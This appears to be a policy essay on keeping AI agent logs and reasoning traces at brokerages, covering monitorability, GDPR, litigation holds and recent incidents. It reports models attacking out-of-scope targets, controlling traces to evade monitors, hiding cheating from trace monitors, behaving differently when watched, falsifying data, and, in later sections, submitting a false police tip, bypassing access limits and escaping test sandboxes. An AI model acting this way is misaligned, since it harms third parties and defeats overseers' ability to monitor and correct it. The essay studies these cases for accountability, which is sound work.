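A trace can also show that an agent noticed a limit before crossing it. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in the same system card, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and examined runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. In the traces of all these runs, Astra discussed what was in scope, yet it often went on to attack targets outside it. Without the traces, an investigator might have concluded that the model overlooked the limit. No real systems were at risk, and Astra often considered in its traces that the setting might be simulated, so the result may not predict how it would behave elsewhere.

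Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The institute's tests suggest the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. That weakens the argument from necessity, because more decisions now need no written reasoning, as with the retirement client's simple sum.

Models have also become better at controlling their traces. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The Astra tests gave models instructions about the style or content of their traces. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the underlying model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its reasoning, which the company treats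 as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

A model that can control its trace doesn't necessarily use that ability to deceive. OpenAI's worst results came from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the trace.

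Anthropic can already examine the numerical activity inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this method linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Such awareness can affect a model's behaviour whether or not it appears in the text. A brokerage that uses a hosted model has no access to this evidence, and an archive of prompts and traces wouldn't contain it.

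### What a summary leaves out

Most brokerages would have only a second model's summary of the trace, so the examiner would see an influence on the agent only if the trace mentions it and the summary keeps that mention. If traces mention it 70% of the time and summaries keep 50% of those mentions, the examiner will see it 35% of the time. The 50% is an assumption, since direct measurements of what providers' summaries leave out seem to be scarce.

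There is some indirect evidence that text written for users contains less information than the trace. Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors got more information when they could read the reasoning behind the reply than when they saw only the reply.

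A summary of a reasoning trace has to leave something out, and a summary of the main argument will naturally drop doubts and side remarks, even if the separate model that writes it has no tendency to omit awkward details. Suppose an agent notes in its trace that the client's risk score is ten years old, decides to use it anyway, and spends the next page on trade sizes. "Compared two trade sizes and chose the larger given the three-year horizon" would be a fair summary, but it would omit the agent's decision to rely on the old score, which is what the client's lawyer most needs to know.

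If the trace gives a misleading reason, the summary will probably repeat it. The brokerage can't check the summary against the full trace, because its copy of the trace is encrypted. It should therefore label the summary as a summary in its archive, so that nobody later presents it as the agent's own reasoning.

### What a duty to keep traces might do to them

Korbak and colleagues considered a related proposal, that developers should show users the full trace. They warned that this could create pressure to train models to produce traces that "look safe" and avoid legal and reputational risks, which might make the traces less useful for monitoring. They did not recommend for or against the proposal. A duty to keep traces for examiners would create legal risk more directly than showing them to users.

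A brokerage can't retrain its provider's model, but it can choose a different one. Suppose models A and B each make 10 unsuitable sales in 1,000 runs, and A's traces reveal the problem in eight cases and B's in two. An examiner who read all the traces would find four times as many problems with A, although clients did equally badly with both. Even with no intent to deceive, a firm that wanted a clean examination would switch to B, and a provider that wanted to keep its financial customers would have a reason to make its next model more like B.

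Anwar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what direct pressure on reasoning traces can do. They trained a small model to pass the coding tests it could see while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its traces. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests, and found that a monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. Further training to make the traces more informative partly reversed the damage, raising the detection rate to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest runs.

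That pressure was much harsher than anything a record rule would impose. Pressure for brevity is milder and more likely, since firms pay for every token of reasoning and would have to store the traces they receive. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, its score on the science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their repair method recovered 56% of the loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length.

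The method rewards a trace for helping to predict the output beyond what the prompt reveals. This is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. If the prompt leaves an even chance between selling $40,000 and $80,000, and the trace makes the choice certain, the trace supplies one bit. This is useful for a monitor that lacks the output. But a regulator already has the order, and a trace that just ended "so sell $80,000" would score well without explaining the decision. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness improved along with their gains, so the method may also help reveal the agent's reasons.

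Knowing about an observer may also change what a model does or writes. In one OpenAI test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make its traces disproportionately short. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. A brokerage whose system prompt said that examiners would read the log might therefore get better conduct, shorter traces or both. Not mentioning the archive in the prompt would be safer.

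It is far from certain that retention would make traces worse. Traces can deteriorate without it. Astra's did, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on their content. Developers also have their own reasons to protect traces, which they use to study their models. Anthropic (2025) stated that when it developed Claude Opus 4.5, it continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning.

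Traders have long known that compliance staff can read their messages, and many choose their words accordingly, yet those messages remain useful evidence. But a cautious trader changes only his own messages, while a change in one model's training affects the traces at every firm that uses it.

If examiners penalised firms for alarming sentences in the traces, firms would look for models that didn't write them. If examiners judged firms by whether the trades suited the clients, and used traces only to find out what had gone wrong, a firm would gain much less from a model with bland traces. It might prefer model A, whose traces would help it find and fix unsuitable sales before a client complained.

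### What each part of the log can prove

The parts of the log for the retirement run support different conclusions.

| Part of the log | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, matched against the order system | The agent asked to sell 800 shares at a certain time | Why it chose that number |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | What the client asked for and what material the agent had | Which parts of the material made a difference |
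| Reasoning trace | Which facts and options the agent wrote about before it acted | Influences that the trace omits, and whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Reasoning summary | Roughly what the trace covered, according to another model | Anything that the summary dropped |
| Explanation given after a complaint | How the representative or the agent accounts for the trade now | Whether that was the reason at the time |

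If the reasoning trace and the tool calls disagree, an examiner should usually rely on the tool calls. When peralice tested Fable 5.2, the automated grader flagged some solutions that at first looked honest. A closer look showed that the model's descriptions used slightly different numbers from its code, and that the differences mattered. Similarly, if the retirement agent writes in its trace that it checked two prices but the log contains no price query, the examiner has evidence that the agent traded without checking them and that the trace is inaccurate.

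It is fairer to judge traces against human explanations than against perfect accuracy. Psychologists have long known that people give sincere, plausible reasons for their choices while overlooking things that influenced them. The representative who approved the retirement trades would also be explaining herself after a year of rising stocks, while facing a complaint and perhaps the loss of her job. The agent, by contrast, wrote its trace before anyone knew how the trades would turn out, but a lawyer can question the representative under oath.

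An investigator can also put follow-up questions to an agent. OpenAI found that doing so made models' behaviour easier to detect, especially when the original traces were short, but it gave the models the original prompt, trace and answer along with the questions. A brokerage would need the same material and access to the same model. Even then, the replies may be unreliable. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a simulated research task 10,000 times for the Astra system card. The model falsified data in 17 runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned.

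Rerunning the request may be more informative than asking about it. Suppose the brokerage runs it 100 times with last year's recommendation in the client's file and 100 times without. The agent proposes the $80,000 sale 70 times in the first set and 40 times in the second. If the old recommendation never discourages the larger sale, it accounts for about 30 of the 70, so there is about a 43% chance that it caused the proposal in the client's case. This estimate is a better basis for a decision than a trace that doesn't mention the recommendation, and it doesn't require readable reasoning. But it does require saved inputs and a model that the provider still runs.

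## What retention costs in privacy and legal exposure

The client in the retirement run typed a single sentence, but the log of her run also contains her income, her net worth, all her holdings and the agent's comments on them. If she had added that her husband has Parkinson's disease and may need expensive care, the agent would probably have mentioned this in its reasoning, because it affects how much risk the couple can take. The software would also have sent her words back to the model with every later call. Her husband's diagnosis could then appear in the log a dozen times, though he isn't a client.

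An email archive also holds private material, but only what somebody chose to send, whereas an agent log includes whatever the agent opened while working. If the retirement agent searched for the client by surname and the database returned eleven accounts, the log would include ten strangers' balances. According to AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the problem grows when one component serves several purposes, because its log then gathers personal data from all of them. A vendor that runs agents for fifty brokerages could easily end up with such a log.

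Agents also need passwords or access tokens (temporary digital keys) to get into other systems. A well-built agent never shows them to the model, but a poorly built one writes them into the tool call, and staff sometimes paste passwords into prompts. A token that expires in an hour is harmless by the next day, but a password that nobody changes would still let anyone who found it in a three-year archive into client accounts.

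Staff also ask chatbots things they wouldn't put in an email. A representative who types "Do I have to tell her about the fee?" may be checking before she acts, just as her firm would want. Two years later, an arbitrator could read the same question as a plan to hide the fee.

### What European law lets a firm keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how much of this a firm can store. It can apply to a US brokerage that has an office in the EU or offers services to people there, but its effect is clearest if the retirement run happens at a firm in Madrid.

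Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR restrict large archives of personal data. Data minimisation means that a firm may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means that it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 also gives people the right to have their data erased, for example when the firm no longer needs it, or when they object and the firm has no overriding reason to keep it. A firm that breaks these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

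The right to erasure does not apply to data that EU or national law requires the firm to keep. If the client asks the Madrid firm in month 14 to delete everything, the firm still has to keep her message and the orders, because MiFID II requires it to store communications about client orders for years. No law clearly requires it to keep the reasoning trace, so it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests" to do so. The AEPD says a firm relying on this basis must identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary, and weigh the interest against the person's rights. Keeping traces for six months to investigate complaints would be fairly easy to defend. Keeping them for five years would be much harder to defend, unless she had already threatened to sue, in which case the firm could use the GDPR's exception for data needed for legal claims.

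An American rule wouldn't change this, because under Article 6 a legal obligation justifies processing only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state. If the Madrid firm belonged to a US broker-dealer and the SEC made agent logs regulated records, it couldn't simply cite the SEC's rule to a Spanish client who wanted her trace erased. It would have to argue that its interest in obeying American law outweighed her objection.

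A firm that archives everything out of caution is in a weak position, because no statute requires it to keep the extra records. A precise duty in European law to keep agent logs would remove most of the conflict, but a vague one would leave each firm to guess which items the exemption covers. The duty would also have to be proportionate. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies store data about everyone's calls and messages for up to two years, because it went further than necessary. A duty limited to runs that move clients' money would be much easier to defend than one that covered every prompt.

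The GDPR also gives firms a reason to keep logs. If the agent had made a decision that seriously affected the client, without human involvement, she could ask the firm to explain how it had used her data. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result. A firm that had deleted the log could describe how its agent usually works, but might struggle to explain the decision in her case.

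Model providers send encrypted signatures instead of readable reasoning. A signature from the retirement run probably contains personal data about the client and her husband, but the firm can't read it, redact it or show it to her. The firm would probably struggle to show that storing it for five years is necessary.

### What the privacy regulators recommend

*Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, says that no other European authority had published anything on agents comparable in depth to the guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. In the AEPD's view, logs let a firm audit what its agents did and deter abuse, but they can also turn into "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use the agents.

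Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends both detailed logging and limits on what is kept. To make agents traceable, it suggests recording the information that all reasoning processes used, the sources they accessed and the services they called. To make decisions repeatable, it suggests also keeping the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. But it also tells firms to log only what is essential for traceability and security, to replace users' names with codes, and to set retention periods, whose length it leaves to each organisation.

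One of its suggestions does reconcile these aims. Shared components, such as the model, would record each request's source and type but not its content. The firm would keep the content in a separate log for each purpose. In the retirement run, the provider and the vendor would store no text, so the brokerage would have the only full copy. The brokerage could still check its archive for gaps by comparing it with the provider's count of calls, which contains nothing about the client.

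The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published less on logs. In a January 2026 report on agents, which it describes as early thoughts, the ICO warns that agents may process more personal information than a task requires and may infer sensitive facts, such as someone's health, without anyone intending it. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the ICO also suggests that organisations may need a separate system to monitor agents' logs, interpret them and step in if necessary. That system would read everything in the logs, so it would need the same limits on access as a human reviewer.

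### The staff in the log

An agent log also records what the people who work with the agent do. Say a representative approves 40 agent-drafted client messages a day, each about 300 words long. The log shows when each draft appeared on her screen and when she clicked to approve it. At 250 words a minute, a draft takes 72 seconds to read, so if she typically clicks after six seconds, the log shows that she isn't reading them.

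An examiner would want to know how long an employee takes to approve an agent's actions, because that may be the only evidence of whether the human approval means anything. But the same data tracks the pace of her work, and her manager could use it to decide her bonus. The AEPD warns that logs can amount to a profile of the employees who use an agent. The National Archives' scenario, in which a security department extracts one employee's part of a general log, shows how easily a log can be put to a new purpose.

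Employers in Europe have to be open about monitoring staff through agent records. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2017 that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose company read his private messages, partly because its courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. US law is more permissive, though New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Using coded names, as Spain's data protection authority (the AEPD) suggests, would help protect employees' privacy. A reviewer could see that "user 17" approves drafts in six seconds, but would learn who she is only if the firm opened an investigation.

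Clients may also have a right to some of this data. The AEPD notes that a person could ask to see prompts that staff wrote about them. A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice suggests that this access has limits. The court held that a Finnish bank's customer, who had also worked there, could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but normally not their names.

### Limiting the damage without losing the evidence

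A brokerage could reduce the privacy risk of its logs in several ways, but most of these would also make the logs less useful to an investigator.

Redaction at capture means software removes sensitive text before the log reaches the archive. It works well with WORM storage because the sensitive text is never written there. Passwords and access tokens are easy to redact, since the software can replace each one with a label such as "trading system credential 4" and an investigator loses almost nothing. Other details are harder to remove without losing evidence. If the software deletes the mention of the husband's illness, the $80,000 sale may look arbitrary. If it deletes the ten strangers' balances, nobody can tell whether the agent mistook one of those accounts for the client's.

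Redaction software also makes mistakes, which can't be corrected in fixed storage. If each of 10,000 runs a day contains 30 items that the software should remove, and it misses 1% of them, it leaves 3,000 more in the archive every day. The firm can't redact required records anyway, because it has to keep the client's message as she wrote it.

Replacing an account number with its hash, or digital fingerprint, is a poor way to protect it. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer that calculates 100 million hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this for as long as the key stays secret.

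With separate storage, the log refers to "client 7F3" and a table kept elsewhere links that code to her name. The firm can delete her line from the table while the log stays in unalterable storage. Until it does, an investigator has all the same information. After the deletion, the log is still useful for studying the agent's general behaviour. Someone with access to the order system could often still connect it to her complaint, because the log shows a sale of 800 shares at a certain second and the order system records whose shares they were. Under the GDPR, such a log is still personal data in the firm's hands.

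A firm can go further by destroying encryption keys. It encrypts each client's records with a separate key and stores the encrypted text in the archive. To erase a client's data, it destroys that client's key. The archive doesn't change, so a hash chain calculated over the encrypted text remains valid. An investigator can confirm that a record existed on a certain day and hasn't been altered since, but can't read it.

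Encrypting each client's records and destroying the key to erase them is probably the best match for storage that nobody may alter. But SEC rules require a firm to be able to produce its electronic records in readable form, so destroying the key to a required record too early would be much the same as deleting the record. One key per client therefore isn't enough. The firm would need different keys for material with different retention periods, and new ones every month so that old material can expire. For 100,000 clients and two retention periods, that comes to 2.4 million keys a year, which at 32 bytes each take up only 77 megabytes. Keeping track of them is harder, since one forgotten backup of a key leaves the records readable. A run that covers many clients, like the overnight check for excessive risk, also has to be split up by client before encryption.

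Regulators might not accept that making encrypted data practically inaccessible counts as erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority said only that this moves closer to the effects of erasure.

Logging every access to the archive removes no evidence and works with any kind of storage. It discourages a curious employee from looking up a neighbour's finances, and it lets the firm see what a thief has read. But it doesn't reduce the data the firm holds, so it can't satisfy a request for erasure, and it creates another record about staff.

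The brokerage could combine these methods in the retirement run, as in this illustration.

| Material | Treatment | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens and passwords | Replace with a label at capture | Some will slip through |
| Ten strangers' accounts | Remove balances at capture, keep coded account numbers | An investigator must look up the balances elsewhere |
| The client's message and the orders | Keep in full, under a key that lasts for the legal period | The husband's illness stays on file for years |
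| Readable reasoning or its summary | Encrypt under a separate key and destroy it after six months | No use for a complaint in month 14 |
| The representative's name and click times | Coded name, with the real one stored separately | Colleagues may guess who she is |
| Access to any of this | Log the reader, the time and the reason | Doesn't stop a determined insider |

### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

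A court can suspend schedules like this. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could find out how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "preserve everything" order, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still hadn't told the court whether it would save those chats voluntarily. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including any that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws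 might require it to delete.

Gülen (2025), in *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*, reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to preserve ChatGPT chats on June 26, which conflicted with OpenAI's standard policy of deleting unsaved chats after 30 days. OpenAI told customers that the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero data retention agreements, for whom there was no stored data to preserve.

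The duty ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, presumably because those places have the GDPR or a similar law. OpenAI kept chats that many people had deleted during those four and a half months, even though those people had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

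The parties then fought over which logs OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised logs but wanted to produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. In early December, she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had raised no new facts, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026.

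Wang thought that even logs without the publishers' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she considered sufficient for users' privacy. The sample was at most 0.2% of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with what remained. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it began filtering out protected text.

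The court accepted privacy as a reason to remove names from the logs and limit access to them, but not to withhold them. A brokerage should expect similar treatment, so it is worth setting up coded names and separate keys before anyone sues.

The case also illustrates the weakness of redaction. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, complained that OpenAI had redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that the redactions obscured the names of news outlets and reporters, according to court filings. That is only the publishers' account. But in a lawsuit about newspaper articles, an investigator most needs to search for those names, and a general tool for removing personal details cannot take that into account.

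### *Heppner* and the limits of privilege

Lawyers can keep some documents out of a dispute by claiming privilege, but privilege is unlikely to protect much of an agent log. The best-known ruling on AI material is Judge Jed Rakoff's in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

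Rakoff ruled on February 10, 2026, that prosecutors could read the reports Heppner had produced with Claude, and gave his reasons a week later. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers, and Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but decided he hadn't sought it from Claude. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work didn't apply, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the reports and the reports didn't reflect their strategy.

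According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), the court applied ordinary principles that have nothing to do with technology, so commentators who concluded that using AI automatically waives privilege overstated the ruling. Judge Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected material that a party had prepared with AI. A business account with stricter terms would also support a stronger claim of confidentiality than Heppner's account did.

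The log of the retirement run wouldn't be privileged under any of these readings, because the agent was doing ordinary business. The ruling matters more after the client complains. If the firm's lawyer has an agent reconstruct the run and list the weak points in the firm's defence, a court may well protect that analysis, but it probably won't if the worried representative does the same on her personal account. She also can't count on the provider's deletion policy, since the FBI got Heppner's documents from his home, not from Anthropic.

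### Why firms fear their own files

A company that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting anything that may be relevant (a legal hold). In US federal courts, the other side can demand anything relevant and proportionate to the case that isn't privileged. If the client sends an angry letter in month 14, the brokerage has to suspend deletion of her records and any automatic destruction of her keys, and tell its vendor to do the same.

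The timing of the hold gives firms a reason to delete early. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that lost electronic evidence only if the party should have been preserving it at the time. The court therefore normally couldn't use this rule against a firm that routinely destroyed the trace in month six, before anyone expected a dispute. If the firm still has the trace in month 14, it must keep it and will probably have to hand it over.

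Handing logs over also used to be expensive because people had to read them. If 500 clients sued over the same agent, and each had four of the long runs that take ten hours to read, the reading would take 20,000 hours and cost $1 million at $50 an hour. A model could now read them for about $400 at the price assumed earlier, so the contents of the logs are a more serious worry than the cost of reading them. Prompts such as the one about the fee look bad out of context, and the reasoning traces for several hundred clients may each contain a sentence like "the risk score is out of date, but I will use it".

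### What a missing log can cost

Deleting the log can also hurt the firm. In influential rulings in 2003 and 2004, a federal court found that UBS staff had deleted emails relevant to a discrimination suit by Laura Zubulake, a former saleswoman at the bank. The judge told the jury it could assume the missing emails would have hurt UBS, and the jury awarded her $29 million. Under Rule 37(e), a court can now give that instruction only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, though it can take milder steps if the loss caused harm.

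OpenAI faces a similar demand. The News Plaintiffs allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations and kept deleting logs after Wang's order. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their work on a large scale, to tell the jury about this finding, and to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for some of them accusing OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". These are allegations, and the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the court agreed to their demand, the publishers' account would be used in place of the records OpenAI no longer has.

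A brokerage can follow every rule and still lack the records it needs to defend itself. Customers usually bring disputes to FINRA arbitration, where they can file a claim up to six years after the event. If a client files in year four, the firm may no longer have the agent's log, while she still has her account statements and a clear memory of asking for less risk. If the agent did weigh her circumstances carefully, the deleted log would have been the firm's best evidence.

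Whether a firm gains from keeping logs depends on what they would show. For example, a firm might face 100 complaints of $20,000 each. Without logs, arbitrators side with the client half the time, and the firm pays $1 million. With logs, the arbitrators find that the agent made a mistake in 30 cases, and the firm pays $600,000. But the logs may also show that the same mistake affected 60 clients who never complained. If the firm has to compensate them too, it pays another $1.2 million, and its total of $1.8 million is more than it would have paid without logs.

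But those 60 clients would have been worse off. The firm's extra cost in this example is money it already owed them, so a regulator has little reason to count it against a retention duty. The loss of privacy is different because it falls on people like the sick husband and the ten strangers, who get nothing in return for having their details on file.

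## Whether kept logs have led to anyone being held to account

A saved log protects clients only if somebody later uses it to correct a mistake or hold someone responsible, and that takes several more steps.

For the log of the retirement client's run to lead to anyone being held to account, it has to exist, and somebody has to search it and find the unsuitable sale early enough to put it right. The client, an arbitrator or a regulator has to be able to see the findings. Somebody then has to decide whether the brokerage, the vendor or the model provider was responsible. Finally, there has to be a consequence, such as compensation, a fine or a change to the agent.

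A retention duty directly ensures only that the log exists. Suppose logs survive for half of an agent's serious mistakes, and each of the five steps between a surviving log and someone being held to account succeeds 80% of the time. About 16 mistakes in 100 then lead to someone being held to account, and a rule that saved every log would raise this to 33. But if one of those steps, searching the log, happens only a tenth of the time, the same rule raises the number from two to four.

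There seems to be no public case of a brokerage's agent logs leading to a penalty. AI developers have published more about their own logs, mostly from tests, and these accounts show where the process tends to fail.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on the page's form and submitted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

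The police learned of the false tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic and the website had therefore both held a record of the tip for 81 days. The website's record only confirmed what Anthropic had already found, though it would have been valuable if Anthropic had lost or altered its own.

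Anthropic published the case two days later, along with others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

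Most of these cases came from a transcript review that began in July, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests in which the model was supposed to have no internet access. It then widened the search to any run in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that gave it access on purpose. Anthropic first looked for serious break-ins in those runs, found none, and then looked for milder cases.

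That order probably explains most of the delay. The Philadelphia run wasn't a cybersecurity test and involved no break-in, so it would have been near the back of the queue. *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an article written by an AI model, notes that the police statement also gives the date September 28. If that is when Anthropic found the tip, as seems likely, finding it took 72 days and telling the police took another nine.

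The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. But the order of Anthropic's search seems reasonable, because a company that suspects its models have broken into other people's computers should look for those cases first. The more obvious failure is that nothing checked the run when it happened. An automatic rule that stopped the model before it submitted a form to a police website would not have needed an archive.

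Outsiders can see only part of what the review found. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. It also leaves out the names of the organisations, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without these details nobody else can check whether "minimal" is accurate. The public knows about Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement, quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The operator of da.gd, one of the URL shorteners, had contacted Anthropic themselves.

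Some consequences did follow. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models. The logs led to these useful changes, but Anthropic made them by choice and could legally have skipped the review.

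### What a search can miss

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to its test. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, says this inspired Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems.

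At least one of these had happened in April, about three months before anyone recognised what its log showed. The logs were still there, but Anthropic had no reason to look at them, so a longer retention period wouldn't have helped.

The review also missed an incident. It relied on an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

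Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which at ten minutes each would have taken people 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 770 people. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe.

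This is the best available evidence that a company can search a very large archive of agent logs. It is weaker evidence that the search finds every incident, because a Claude model reviewed the actions of other Claude models and might miss the same problems they do. The search did find the four known incidents, which is a helpful check, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like.

A search also finds only what its designers ask for. Anthropic published this result on September 9, more than seven weeks after the false tip. If the Philadelphia run was among the 481 million transcripts, the reviewer could have read and correctly passed over it, because a false tip is less severe than a break-in. Similarly, if a brokerage told its reviewing model to look for unauthorised trades, the model would pass over an authorised sale that was wrong for the client.

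Random sampling can reveal drift after a model update, but it would probably have missed the July incidents, which involved six runs in 141,006. A firm that read one run in a hundred would have had only a 6% chance of picking any of the six. A firm has to search every run to find a rare and serious event.

### Readers from outside

METR's part in the discovery was partly luck, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to share them with METR. But preparing files for an outsider often makes gaps easier to notice, because somebody has to list what exists.

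Anthropic has since commissioned METR to investigate more broadly. SecurityWeek reports that METR has wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. The details matter to other people too. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 third parties installed it. The model then used the package to get into a real security company's systems.

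METR is independent of Anthropic, but it can read the logs because Anthropic agreed to let it. A brokerage can't refuse a FINRA examination or end it after eight weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was in a stronger position because it ran its own tests. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI itself disclosed the problem on August 4 and included the number of runs, so readers could calculate how often it occurred. Anthropic's report on its own cases gives no such figure. Anthropic's assessment of AISI's transcripts followed in October, alongside an independent report.

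AISI was independent of the company that made the model, but it wasn't a neutral observer, because it ran the model itself. It had left internet access on, which it no longer does as standard, and it deserves some credit for reporting this weakness in its own procedures as well as the model's conduct.

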